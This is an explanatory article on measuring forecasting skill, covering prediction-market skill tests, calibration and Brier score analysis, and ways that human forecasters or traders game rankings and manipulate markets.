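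Some traders profit by supplying liquidity, which means leaving offers for others to accept. Someone who offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52 makes 4 cents whenever other people take both offers, even with no view about the event. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that successful traders tend to post offers, while unsuccessful ones tend to accept them. The winners' offers also turned out well when the questions settled, so their profits didn't come only from the gap between buying and selling prices.

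#### A few large wins

Akey and colleagues report that the top 1% of profitable users on Polymarket took 76.5% of all profits. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), by three of the same researchers, reports that about 40% of users made money and that the top 0.1% of traders took roughly half of all gains.

Such concentration doesn't show that the winners are skilled. If 100,000 people each bet $100 on a separate, unrelated event, buying contracts that cost 5 cents and have a 5% chance of paying out, about 5,000 of them will make $1,900 each and the rest will lose their $100. On a smaller scale, Jia and Sun's copying system made $44 on 283 purchases in simulated trading, but it would have lost $12 without one cryptocurrency bet that made $56.

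Groups of traders can also owe their results to one event. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, a study of Kalshi's 2024 US election markets, Crane and Strumpf (2026) found that people with more than 5,000 trades had the highest returns and those with a single trade had the lowest. In the main contest, the busiest traders had placed 64% of their volume on Trump, who won, while single-trade users had placed 73% of theirs on Harris. The gap in returns may reflect skill, but it might have looked very different if Harris had won.

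Lasting profit would be a stronger sign of skill. Akey and colleagues found that monthly results were modestly persistent, but warn that this may come from which accounts are in the sample, for example if people who lose money stop trading. Jia and Sun selected 1,101 wallets with good recent records and tried to predict which would make money the following week. When they left out results of exactly zero, knowing whether a wallet had made money the week before improved the Brier score of these predictions only from 0.2480 to 0.2459, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

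### Testing 1.72 million accounts for skill

*Prediction Market Accuracy*, a 2026 working paper by Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, is the largest attempt to separate skill from luck. It covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that the trades were on 98,906 events.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the test in detail. The researchers kept each account's events, markets, prices, trade sizes and timing, but chose at random whether the account had bought or sold. They kept or reversed all its trades on an event together, because bets on "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" are really one bet. They did this 10,000 times per account and compared the real profit with the simulated ones. An account passed as skilled if fewer than 5% of the simulations did as well.

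For example, an account that bet the same amount at 50 cents on each of ten events and won nine would pass, because bets in random directions would do that well only about 1% of the time. An account with eight wins would narrowly fail, because random bets would do that well 5.5% of the time. An account that made $100,000 on one event and lost $100 on each of nine others would clearly fail, because half of the simulations would also win the large bet.

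| Class | Result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Profit that random directions would rarely match | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | Profit that random directions could easily match | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Loss that random directions could easily match | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | Loss that random directions would rarely match | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Identified separately by how they trade | 0.1% |

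Only about one in ten profitable accounts passed the test. Lucky winners took 69% of all gains, while skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30%. An organiser who recruited people simply because they had made money would therefore mostly get people who may just have been lucky.

Up to 5% of accounts with no skill would pass the test by luck, so the figure of 3.14% isn't evidence of skill by itself. The researchers got better evidence by repeating the test on events they had set aside at random. Of the accounts classed as skilled on the other events, 44% passed again, compared with about 10% in studies of mutual-fund managers.

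#### What the test can't show

The test measures whether an account chose the right side, given everything else about its trades. An account gets no credit for picking good questions to bet on or for betting more when confident, because the simulations keep those choices unchanged. The test also needs repeated decisions, so the main analysis covers accounts that traded on at least ten events. Someone who made one brilliant forecast can't pass, and neither can an account opened to exploit a single piece of inside information.

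A trader with no special knowledge can also pass by always buying heavy favourites. Suppose someone buys contracts at 95 cents on ten unrelated events that each really have a 95% chance of happening. They have about a 60% chance of winning all ten. Choosing the direction of each trade at random would match that record only once in 1,024 tries, so the test would class them as skilled. The problem shrinks as an account trades on more events, but over 100 such bets this trader would still pass about 12% of the time. Some of the 44% who passed twice may have done so through a persistent habit like this rather than skill.

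Even a genuinely skilled trader may not have the skills an organisation wants. Nechepurenko points out that a skilled account might belong to someone who reads basketball injury news quickly, compares prices across sites or has secret information. Sports and politics each made up about 36% of trading volume, and cryptocurrency another 19%, so an organisation looking for geopolitical forecasters would need separate results for each subject. It would also need to know who the traders are, but *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

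#### Is 3% a small minority?

Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, concludes that the market's accuracy comes from "a small, highly informed minority" rather than the wisdom of crowds. These traders respond to news as soon as it arrives, and their trades predict later prices and final outcomes. The majority of accounts do most of the trading without making prices more accurate, and their losses fund the informed traders' profits.

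But 3.14% of the accounts is 54,477, about 200 times the number of superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project's final season. A group that large may still benefit from the wisdom of crowds, because its members may know different things and correct each other's mistakes. The result shows that most traders contribute little, but not that a few dozen experts could replace the market.

### Skill at predicting when

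*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, October 2026) applied a similar test to a narrower skill. Polymarket often offers the same question with several deadlines. A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year but unlikely by 28 February.

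Fan and colleagues use such prices to separate the profit from knowing whether something will happen from the profit from knowing when. Let q be the price of a contract, π the price of the one with the latest deadline, and G = q/π the implied chance that the event comes by the earlier deadline if it comes at all. Let y and Y be 1 if the event happens by the earlier and the latest deadline respectively, and 0 if not. The profit on one contract is then

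G(Y − π) + Y(y − G)

where the first part is for "whether" and the second for "when". Someone who bought the February contract at 20 cents made 80 cents. Only 7 of those came from betting that there would be a strike, which the market already expected, and 73 came from the date.

The researchers calculated both parts for 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts on geopolitical questions. They then reversed each account's trades at random, as Gomez-Cram and colleagues had done, and estimated how many were skilled after allowing for accounts that passed by luck.

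| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, at least five questions | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated to be skilled, at least five questions | 0.0% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Estimated to be skilled, at least ten questions | 1.6–1.7% | 7.0–10.7% |
| Passed earlier, and passed again later | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Did not pass earlier, but passed later | 6.4% | 9.0% |

Skill at timing therefore seems to be real but rare. The last two rows compare earlier questions with later ones, which is a harder test of lasting skill than the random split behind the 44% figure. Profit was even more concentrated than skill. The top 1% of the accounts that made money on timing took 80% of the timing profit.

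But these accounts may not have been good at predicting dates. Among accounts active on at least ten questions, those that passed the timing test posted the offer in 62% of their trading volume, against 36% for the others, so they may have profited partly from supplying liquidity. Their recent trades also didn't help predict whether an event would happen within three days, once Fan and colleagues took current prices into account. They may still have known something, since their trades may already have moved those prices.

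Another reason for caution is that the 338 questions came from only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran, so many of them were related. In Jia and Sun's simulations, a test that ignored such links classed accounts as skilled when between 12.5% and 39.4% of them had no skill. When the test allowed for the links, the figure fell to about 0.5%.

### Markets compared with scored polls

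The Good Judgment Project provides the best comparison of markets and tournaments as ways to find skilled forecasters, because it ran both at once and randomly assigned new participants to one or the other. It also eliminated differences in starting capital by giving every trader $10,000 in play money.

Ranks by market earnings were less stable from season to season than ranks by Brier score, with an overall correlation of 0.20 against 0.38. Atanasov and colleagues had expected this difference, because one large bet can decide a trader's result for the season, while a Brier score limits how much any one question can count.

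They had also expected the best traders to do worse than the best tournament forecasters once both groups had to state probabilities, but found no sign of this. After the second season, new superforecasters from both systems joined the same elite teams. Those who had qualified through a market had an average Brier score 0.005 better than those who had qualified by forecasting individually in a tournament, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

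This comparison included only 21 people from the markets and 25 from the individual tournaments, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.01 or more in either direction. Members of the elite teams also shared information, which may have hidden differences between the two groups. The low correlation of 0.20 comes from traders outside the top 2%, so market earnings may still be useful for picking out the very best traders even if they rank ordinary traders poorly.

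Markets were more accurate when their traders had good records. In the project's final season, a market of 122 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.173, against 0.215 for a market of 404 other people on the same 136 questions. Most of the 122 had qualified through the previous season's markets. In the tournaments, the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.156, compared with 0.203 for those of other participants. Accuracy depended much more on who was forecasting than on whether they used a market or a tournament.

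For an organiser starting from nothing who wants to rank individuals, a tournament is better than a market because it gives more stable rankings and records each person's probability on each question. An organisation that already runs a market can invite its top earners to state probabilities on new questions, and Atanasov and colleagues expect such people to keep doing well.

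## Checking calibration and what it can prove

A tournament records every probability each forecaster states, so once enough questions have settled, the organiser can check each forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happened. The results are easy to understand and can show forecasters how to improve. But they are poor evidence of skill, because someone who knows nothing about the events can be perfectly calibrated.

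### Drawing and reading a calibration table

To make a calibration table, the organiser groups a forecaster's questions by stated probability and counts how many events in each group happened. The table below shows the results for an invented forecaster who answered 300 questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency | Range expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
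| 20% | 120 | 12 | 10% | 13–27% |
| 40% | 60 | 21 | 35% | 27–53% |
| 60% | 40 | 27 | 67.5% | 45–75% |
| 80% | 80 | 72 | 90% | 71–89% |

The last column serves as an error bar. For n independent questions with a stated probability of p, it runs two standard errors either side of p:

p ± 2√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a calibrated forecaster, the observed frequency falls inside this range about 95% of the time. This forecaster is too timid, because in every group the observed frequency is further from 50% than the forecast. The gaps at 20% and 80% are too large to attribute to luck, but those at 40% and 60% could easily be luck.

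Overconfident forecasters show the opposite pattern. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Tetlock on optimistic pundits who gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% probability, when 15% of them came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% probability and were right 12% of the time.

Forecasters use many different probabilities, so the organiser usually has to group them into ranges and compare each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. Narrow ranges leave too few questions in each group. If 50 questions fall evenly into ten ranges, each group has five, and in a group of forecasts near 50%, luck alone can move the frequency by about 45 points. Wide ranges can hide errors. Someone whose 60% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and whose 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time, will look perfectly calibrated if the organiser puts equal numbers of both in one group.

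Using more groups also produces more false alarms. With ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 40% chance of falling outside the range at least once. An organiser who sets a pass mark must therefore allow for chance. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) points out that a truthful forecaster can fail a calibration test if the permitted error is too small.

### Splitting the Brier score

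The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate term

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in its group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages count every question equally, so larger groups matter more. The base-rate term is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency, so it depends only on how the questions came out. The split is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same.

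In the table, 132 of the 300 events happened, so b is 0.44 and the split is

0.0079 − 0.1116 + 0.2464 = 0.1427

Timidity therefore accounts for only about 0.008 of this forecaster's score. They would improve their score much more by getting better at telling which events will happen.

The split also explains why someone who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, gets a Brier score of 0.21. All the forecasts fall into one group, and the frequency of rain in that group matches the forecast, so the calibration error is zero. It also matches the overall frequency, so discrimination is zero, and the forecasts can't help anyone choose a drier day. That leaves only the base-rate term, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

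In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always says 50%, and the other says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0. Foster and Vohra's review has a similar example with a third forecaster, who says 90% before wet days and 10% before dry ones. This forecaster is miscalibrated but has a Brier score of 0.01. An organiser who ranked people by calibration would place this forecaster below the one who always says 50%.

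Calibration errors are also hard to compare between people, because luck adds to them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 questions spread evenly over ten groups has an expected calibration error of about 0.017, twice that of the timid forecaster with 300 questions in four groups.

### How to pass without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days by choosing forecasts partly at random. Unlike a forecaster who always says 30%, they don't even need to know how often it rains.

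The randomness is essential. Without it, an opponent who controls the weather and can predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, leaving the forecaster badly miscalibrated. Choosing the forecast at random prevents this, but only if the opponent can't see the choice before deciding on the weather, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization*.

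A forecaster can do this by using their own record. Suppose they state only multiples of 10%, and it has rained on more than 40% of the days when they said 40% and on less than 50% of the days when they said 50%. They choose between these two forecasts at random for the next day. Rain would worsen the record at 40% but improve the record at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. If they choose with the right odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whatever the weather does, so the errors stay small over time. Unless one of the probabilities already matches its record, the forecaster can always find such a neighbouring pair, because it can't rain too rarely on days given 0% or too often on days given 100%.

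Foster and Vohra's review proves the result more generally by treating forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature. The forecaster wants a low calibration error and Nature wants a high one. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted probability and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the order in which the players commit to their strategies doesn't affect what each can guarantee, provided both can randomise. So the forecaster must have a random strategy that works as well without knowing Nature's strategy. However, with forecasts in steps of 10 points, the argument requires a record of many more than 1,000 days.

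#### Stricter tests have the same weakness

Someone who knows nothing can also pass harder tests, such as one that checks calibration separately on days that follow rain. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and is very likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. If such a forecaster always has at least a 95% chance of passing, then some random strategy also has at least a 95% chance, whatever the outcomes are.

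The proof uses the same kind of game. If Nature announced its strategy, the forecaster could state the true probabilities, and the test would have to pass the forecaster almost every time. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do as well without the announcement. Foster and Vohra explain that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. Shmaya later extended the result to essentially every test of a single forecaster based on their forecasts and the outcomes.

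These theorems show that a strategy exists, but not that anyone could carry it out. Foster and Vohra describe a test that is quick to run, but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is so hard that many encryption systems rely on its difficulty. The theorems also no longer apply if the organiser drops the requirement that a truthful forecaster be likely to pass whatever the truth is. Stewart shows that effective tests are generally possible if the organiser starts with beliefs about which patterns of events are likely, and accepts what those beliefs imply is a small chance of failing a true expert.

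Replacing the calibration test with a proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem if there is only one forecaster. A Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone could expect if every day has a 30% chance of rain, but it is poor if a better forecaster could tell the wet days from the dry ones. The organiser can't know which is true without another forecaster to compare against.

### Testing two forecasters against each other

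With two forecasters, an organiser can often identify the informed one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved this for a simple test. For each forecaster, the organiser multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened, then chooses the forecaster with the higher product. This is equivalent to choosing the one with the better total logarithmic score.

Suppose that each day's chance of rain is either 10% or 90%, decided by a coin toss. Someone who doesn't see the coin can say 50% every day and would pass any fair test of calibration, because 50% is the correct probability for anyone without that information. A rival who sees the coin says 10% or 90%. If the likelier outcome occurs on nine days out of ten, then multiplying together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened on those ten days gives the rival a product about 40 times higher.

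The guarantee depends on one of the two forecasters knowing the true probabilities, but the test picks a winner even if neither does. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, imagine a place where the true chance of rain is 50%, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. After five wet days and five dry ones, the first forecaster's product is about 135 times the second's. The organiser is right to prefer the first forecaster, even though 60% is also wrong.

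The two forecasters must also disagree. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test may choose an uninformed forecaster whose forecasts are close to the informed one's on all but a limited number of days. That does little harm to an organiser who only wants good forecasts, but it lets someone look informed by copying. The organiser should therefore collect both forecasts before revealing either.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed another test, called cross-calibration. The organiser looks at all the occasions on which one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%, and does the same for every other pair of forecasts. The event can't happen both 40% and 30% of the time on the same occasions, so if the forecasters keep disagreeing in this way, at least one must fail. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed forecaster will pass in the long run whatever the others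 do, and that an uninformed forecaster competing against an informed one will fail for all but a small set of possible truths (small in a technical sense).

Cross-calibration needs a lot of data. Separating 30% from 40% by two standard errors takes about 100 occasions, and two people who each use ten different probabilities can produce 100 different pairs. Comparing total scores uses every question at once, so it is more practical for most organisers.

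Foster and Vohra cite a proof that when no informed forecaster takes part, uninformed ones can still pass a comparative test independently of each other. Feinberg and Stewart found a stricter version of cross-calibration that almost always prevents two uninformed forecasters from both passing, provided they can't coordinate their random choices. But this version sometimes fails a true expert.

Foster and Hart conclude that people who want to identify expertise should use the Brier score instead of the calibration score, which a forecaster can always make as small as they like.

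### When calibration scores reward false reports

Even a well-informed forecaster may have to lie to get the best calibration score. The timid forecaster in the table said 80% on 80 questions, and 72 of the events happened. If they also say 80% for ten events that they know won't happen, 72 out of 90 will have happened, so their calibration at 80% will be perfect. Under the Brier score, each of those ten terrible forecasts would receive a penalty of 0.64.

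*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that an honest forecaster who is already as good as possible has the same temptation. In the paper's example, events come in threes: a coin flip, then something that certainly won't happen, then something that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 rounds, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about 5, so the honest forecaster looks slightly miscalibrated.

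A dishonest forecaster can remove this error. After heads, they say 50% for the event they know won't happen, and after tails, they say 50% for the one they know will. Every round then adds one event that happened and one that didn't to the 50% group, so the forecaster's calibration is always perfect. Their average Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167 because they are hiding what they know.

Common measures of calibration, including expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and frequency), all reward this strategy. The problem also arises outside contrived cases. For one standard measure, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that dishonest forecasters can do much better than honest ones on any long series of independent events whose chances are not too close to 0% or 100%. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that another measure,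 U-calibration, can also reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

#### What the new measures repair

Haghtalab and colleagues designed a measure that averages the calibration error over random subsets, each containing about half the questions. A dishonest forecast meant to cancel an earlier error will therefore often count when the earlier error doesn't. The measure also treats similar probabilities alike instead of dividing them into separate groups. Honesty isn't always the best strategy, but an honest forecaster's expected penalty is never more than a fixed multiple of the lowest possible one.

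Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that when people forecast events one after another, no measure can always make honesty the best strategy while also reliably giving calibrated forecasts a lower error than miscalibrated ones. In their example, ten coin flips are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. If every flip comes up tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, an honest forecaster's 50% forecasts look badly miscalibrated. If the measure ignores the order of events, the forecaster can then make their record look calibrated by saying 50% for all ten certain events.

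However, changing the measure can make such opportunities very rare. Gokul and colleagues take an existing measure, subtract an allowance for luck and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The advantage of dishonesty then shrinks almost exponentially as the number of questions grows. They also note that earlier researchers found fully truthful measures for forecasts made in a single batch.

Calibration is still not a measure of skill. Any measure that gives calibrated forecasts a low error also gives a low error to a forecaster who says 30% every day, if the event happens on 30% of days. An organiser who ranks people by a proper score can still show them their calibration tables as feedback, because they have no reason to distort their forecasts to improve a table that doesn't affect their ranking.

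### Correcting timid forecasts

If a forecaster is consistently too timid, the organiser can correct their forecasts afterwards. A simple form of a method called Platt scaling replaces each probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%. If a is √3, or about 1.73, the timid forecaster's 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% become 8%, 33%, 67% and 92%. These are close to the actual frequencies of 10%, 35%, 67.5% and 90%, and the Brier score improves from 0.143 to 0.135. Discrimination stays the same, because the correction changes the number attached to each group but not which questions are in it. For the same reason, no correction of this kind could help the forecaster who always says 30%.

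The correction makes forecasts worse if the forecaster was already calibrated. Changing 80% to 92% for events that happen 80% of the time worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.014. Changing 60% to 67% helps only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time. The correction also moves a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth.

#### Do language models hedge?

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that language models tend to hedge towards 50%. The forecasting system they describe, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, mostly uses OpenAI's o3 model. In one example, o3 estimated a 98% chance that a swimming record would survive another month, then lowered it to 97% to hedge against unknown risks. In another, it gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, and the index rose. The second example is weak evidence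 of hedging, because o3 estimated that such indexes had risen in about 61% of past months, so 60% may have been a good forecast.

Correcting a whole set of forecasts provides better evidence. On one set of ForecastBench questions, Platt scaling with the parameter *a* fixed at √3 improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

Underconfident models may be only part of the cause, because the system averages ten separate forecasts for each question, and averaging can itself pull probabilities towards the middle. The superforecasters' combined forecasts on ForecastBench also scored best when pushed towards 0 or 1, with a = 1.72, so the problem isn't unique to AI. o3 dates from April 2025, so an organiser using a newer model should check that model's own record before correcting its forecasts.

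#### Why the correction needs separate questions

An organiser who chooses a correction and judges it on the same questions will partly fit it to luck. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on ten questions and all ten events happen. There is a 35% chance of this even if 90% is exactly right. A correction fitted closely to those results would turn every future 90% into 100%, and the logarithmic score would be infinitely bad the first time such an event failed to happen.

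Alur and colleagues tested this by correcting each forecast using either the results of all the other questions in the same set or an older set of questions from a different benchmark. Platt scaling gave Brier scores of 0.1071 with the same set and 0.1104 with the older one. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any rising curve, gave 0.1097 and 0.1134, and the second score was hardly better than with no correction. The questions used for fitting should therefore be separate from those used for judging, but of the same kind. Fixing a at √3 did better than either method fitted to the older set, so an organiser with little suitable data may do best with a simple rule chosen in advance.

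The organiser should also score forecasts as stated, and keep the corrected versions for decisions. If forecasters know the organiser will apply this correction before scoring, someone who believes 80% should say 69%, which the correction will turn into 80%.

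## Guarding against manipulation

Forecasters can also climb a ranking by copying other people, entering several times, or influencing a market price or how a question is settled. A proper scoring rule does little to stop them, because the score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome.

### Copying the crowd or the leader

Copying the crowd pays because errors in different directions partly cancel in an average. For the Brier score, the size of the advantage is exact:

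average of everyone's Brier scores = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

If forecasts on a question typically lie 10 percentage points from their average, the variance is 0.01. Someone who submits the average will beat the field's average score by 0.01, whatever the outcome. A perfect forecaster gains no more than that over a rival who is always 10 points off, so someone who copies the average can easily pass for a skilled forecaster.

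In a winner-take-all contest, copying the leader can work even better. Suppose a contestant copies all of the leader's forecasts except one, submitting 81% where the leader submitted 80%. The copier will beat the leader if that event happens, which has an 80% chance if the leader's forecast is right.

Organisers can look for copying in the timing of changes to forecasts. A copier's forecasts move towards the crowd's forecast as soon as the site reveals it, or change soon after the leader's do. Being close to the crowd doesn't by itself prove copying, because good forecasters tend to be close to it too. The organiser can also compare people's accuracy before and after the crowd's forecast appears, since a copier will be much less accurate before.

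The simplest way to stop forecasters from copying each other is to hide all forecasts until entries close. The drawback is that people forecast better when they share information, as the Good Judgment Project's teams did. An organiser who needs both a ranking and good forecasts can rank people on their hidden forecasts, then let them see each other's and revise their own. Hiding forecasts also doesn't stop people or bots from copying a market price from another site.

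Alternatively, the organiser can subtract from each entry's score the score of the crowd's forecast just before that entry, so someone who copies the crowd's forecast scores zero. Hanson's market scoring rule does the same, since a trader who leaves the price unchanged earns nothing.

### Entering several times

Someone with several accounts can enter opposite forecasts and publicize only the account that does best. With five yes/no questions, 32 accounts can cover every possible combination of outcomes, so one of them will have a perfect record. Covering every combination is impractical in longer contests, but the best of many accounts will still look much more skilled than its owner is. If 5% of unskilled accounts pass a test of skill by luck, an unskilled person with 20 independent accounts has a 64% chance of passing with at least one.

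In a market, betting on both sides through separate accounts can cost very little. If one account buys Yes at 50 cents and another buys No at 50 cents, their gains and losses cancel, and the owner pays only the trading fees. In contests that pay nothing for a negative score, failed accounts also cost the owner nothing.

The lotteries that reward honest forecasts are especially vulnerable to people who open several accounts. Under ELF, a person of average accuracy who holds two of the n accounts has a 2/n chance of winning, as high as the best possible forecaster could have with one. Paying people by relative score in proportion to their stakes avoids this problem, because someone who splits $10 among ten accounts with the same forecast makes the same total profit or loss as they would by staking it all from one.

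To catch people who enter through several accounts, organisers can look for accounts that share a device or a source of money, or that repeatedly make opposite forecasts. Checking identities before paying prizes is more reliable, but a determined cheat can still recruit friends. A second round on new questions, with one entry per verified person, deals with the problem more directly because an account's luck in the first round won't carry over. If the rules allow several entries per person, as Kaggle's basketball contest did, organisers can score the average of each person's entries instead of the best one.

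### Trading to move a price

Some traders are willing to lose money to change a price. A candidate's supporters may want their side to look like the winner, and a company may want to influence a policy that depends on a market's forecast.

Robin Hanson, who invented the market scoring rule, argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants to bring the price close to a target that the other traders don't know. In this model, the average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can improve average accuracy, because it makes trading on good information more profitable.

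Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and a manipulator pushes the price of a "yes" contract to 70 cents. A "no" contract now costs 30 cents and is worth 40, so an informed trader expects to make 10 cents on each. If researching the question costs $500, the trader must buy more than 5,000 contracts at about this price to come out ahead. A rich manipulator can take the other side of a trade that large. Traders who expect manipulators will do more research, which also corrects other errors in the price.

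*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that prices are more accurate on average when traders know that manipulators may be present. It accepts that a particular manipulative purchase raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. Hanson adds that greater accuracy isn't guaranteed, since the theory rests on assumptions.

#### How long the effects last

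The main studies of real markets disagree about how long the effects last.

| Market | Initial change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | Down 13 points in 14 minutes | Back within an hour |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | Down 44 points in 3 minutes | Back within minutes |
| New York presidential betting, 1880–1944 | Up about 12 points after alleged Democratic attacks | Back in the earlier range within days |
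| Iowa Electronic Markets, 2000 | Return of about 4% in half an hour | Half gone in 2 hours, all within 12 |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | 5 points up or down | 25% gone after a week, 44% after 60 days |

The first four rows come from *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006). A single trader caused the October crash in the TradeSports contracts, which paid out if George W. Bush won re-election. The trader would have lost over 10% of the money by buying the contracts back at once. But the attack cost only about $20,000 and attracted wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000, so it may have been good value as publicity even though the price recovered.

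The New York evidence is weaker because Rhode and Strumpf had to rely on newspaper accusations of manipulation, and real news may have caused some of the price changes. When they included state and city elections, prices were still above their earlier range five days after alleged Democratic attacks.

In the Iowa markets, researchers placed 11 randomly chosen sets of bets themselves, worth $3,116 in total or about 2% of all trading. Two markets depended on the same vote, one paying according to a candidate's share and the other according to who got the most votes. When the researchers moved the price in only one of them, the price in the other hardly changed, which suggests that traders didn't mistake the bets for news. Still, 11 trials could easily miss a small lasting effect.

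Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups, then raised the price by 5 percentage points in one, lowered it by 5 in another and left the third alone. The resulting 10-point gap between the first two groups was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

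These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and the researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency (then worth $2) to move. A trader who corrected a manipulated price could usually expect to make well under a dollar, and could only give it to charity. Hanson's argument depends on informed traders having enough to gain, so the experiment doesn't refute it for large markets, but it shows that traders can't be relied on to correct prices when little money is at stake.

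The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In a follow-up with 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Six days later, the gap between the groups had shrunk substantially but was still there.

Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, moving 33% of the way back within a week in those with at least the median number and 17% in the rest. They moved 47% of the way back on questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 23% on the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Traders who can see another forecast have less reason to assume that a strange price reflects new information. The size of the change probably matters too, since a fall from 54 to 10 with no news looks absurd, while a move from 54 to 59 looks like an ordinary trade.

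Even so, large markets may not be safe. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that reversing a price change of the same size costs more in a large market, and that an expensive trade may look better informed. Laboratory results are also mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues found that manipulators tried to mislead people forecasting from market prices, but found no evidence that this made the forecasts less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could mislead forecasters and stop the market from combining traders' information.

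An organiser who uses prices to make decisions or score forecasters can average the prices over time. A 44-point fall that lasts an hour lowers a 24-hour average by less than 2 points. Averaging barely reduces the effect of a small change that lasts for weeks, so the organiser should also compare the price with a separate poll of forecasters.

Manipulation affects rankings of traders less than it affects prices. The manipulator usually loses money and falls in the rankings, while traders who bet against the manipulation rise. But those traders may have profited by watching for odd prices, which is a different skill from forecasting events.

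### Bluffing and waiting

A trader can also mislead others for profit. Suppose the price in a market with Hanson's logarithmic rule is 50%, b is 100 and a trader believes the event has a 90% chance. Moving the price straight to 90% gives an expected profit of $36.80. The trader could instead push the price down to 30%, wait for others to react and then raise it to 90%.

| Reaction to the false move | Bluffer's expected profit |
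|---|---|
| Others follow and push the price to 20% | $72.0 |
| Nobody trades | $36.8 |
| Others restore the price to 50% | −$5.8 |

The bluff costs nothing if no other traders react, because the two trades together have the same effect as a single move from 50% to 90%. It doubles the profit if other traders treat it as information, and loses money if they correct it. Bluffing is therefore most tempting in markets where people follow price changes without checking the facts.

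Traders may also gain by delaying their trades. Suppose a merger needs the approval of two boards, each equally likely to approve, and two traders each know how one board voted. The price starts at 25%. A trader whose board approved expects to make $14.4 by trading first and moving the price to 50%. If the other trader trades first and does so honestly, the waiting trader learns both votes and expects to make $34.7. A trader whose board voted no also does better by waiting, expecting $34.7 rather than $28.8. Both traders would therefore like to go last, so the price could stay at 25% until the market is about to close, even though between them they know whether the merger was approved.

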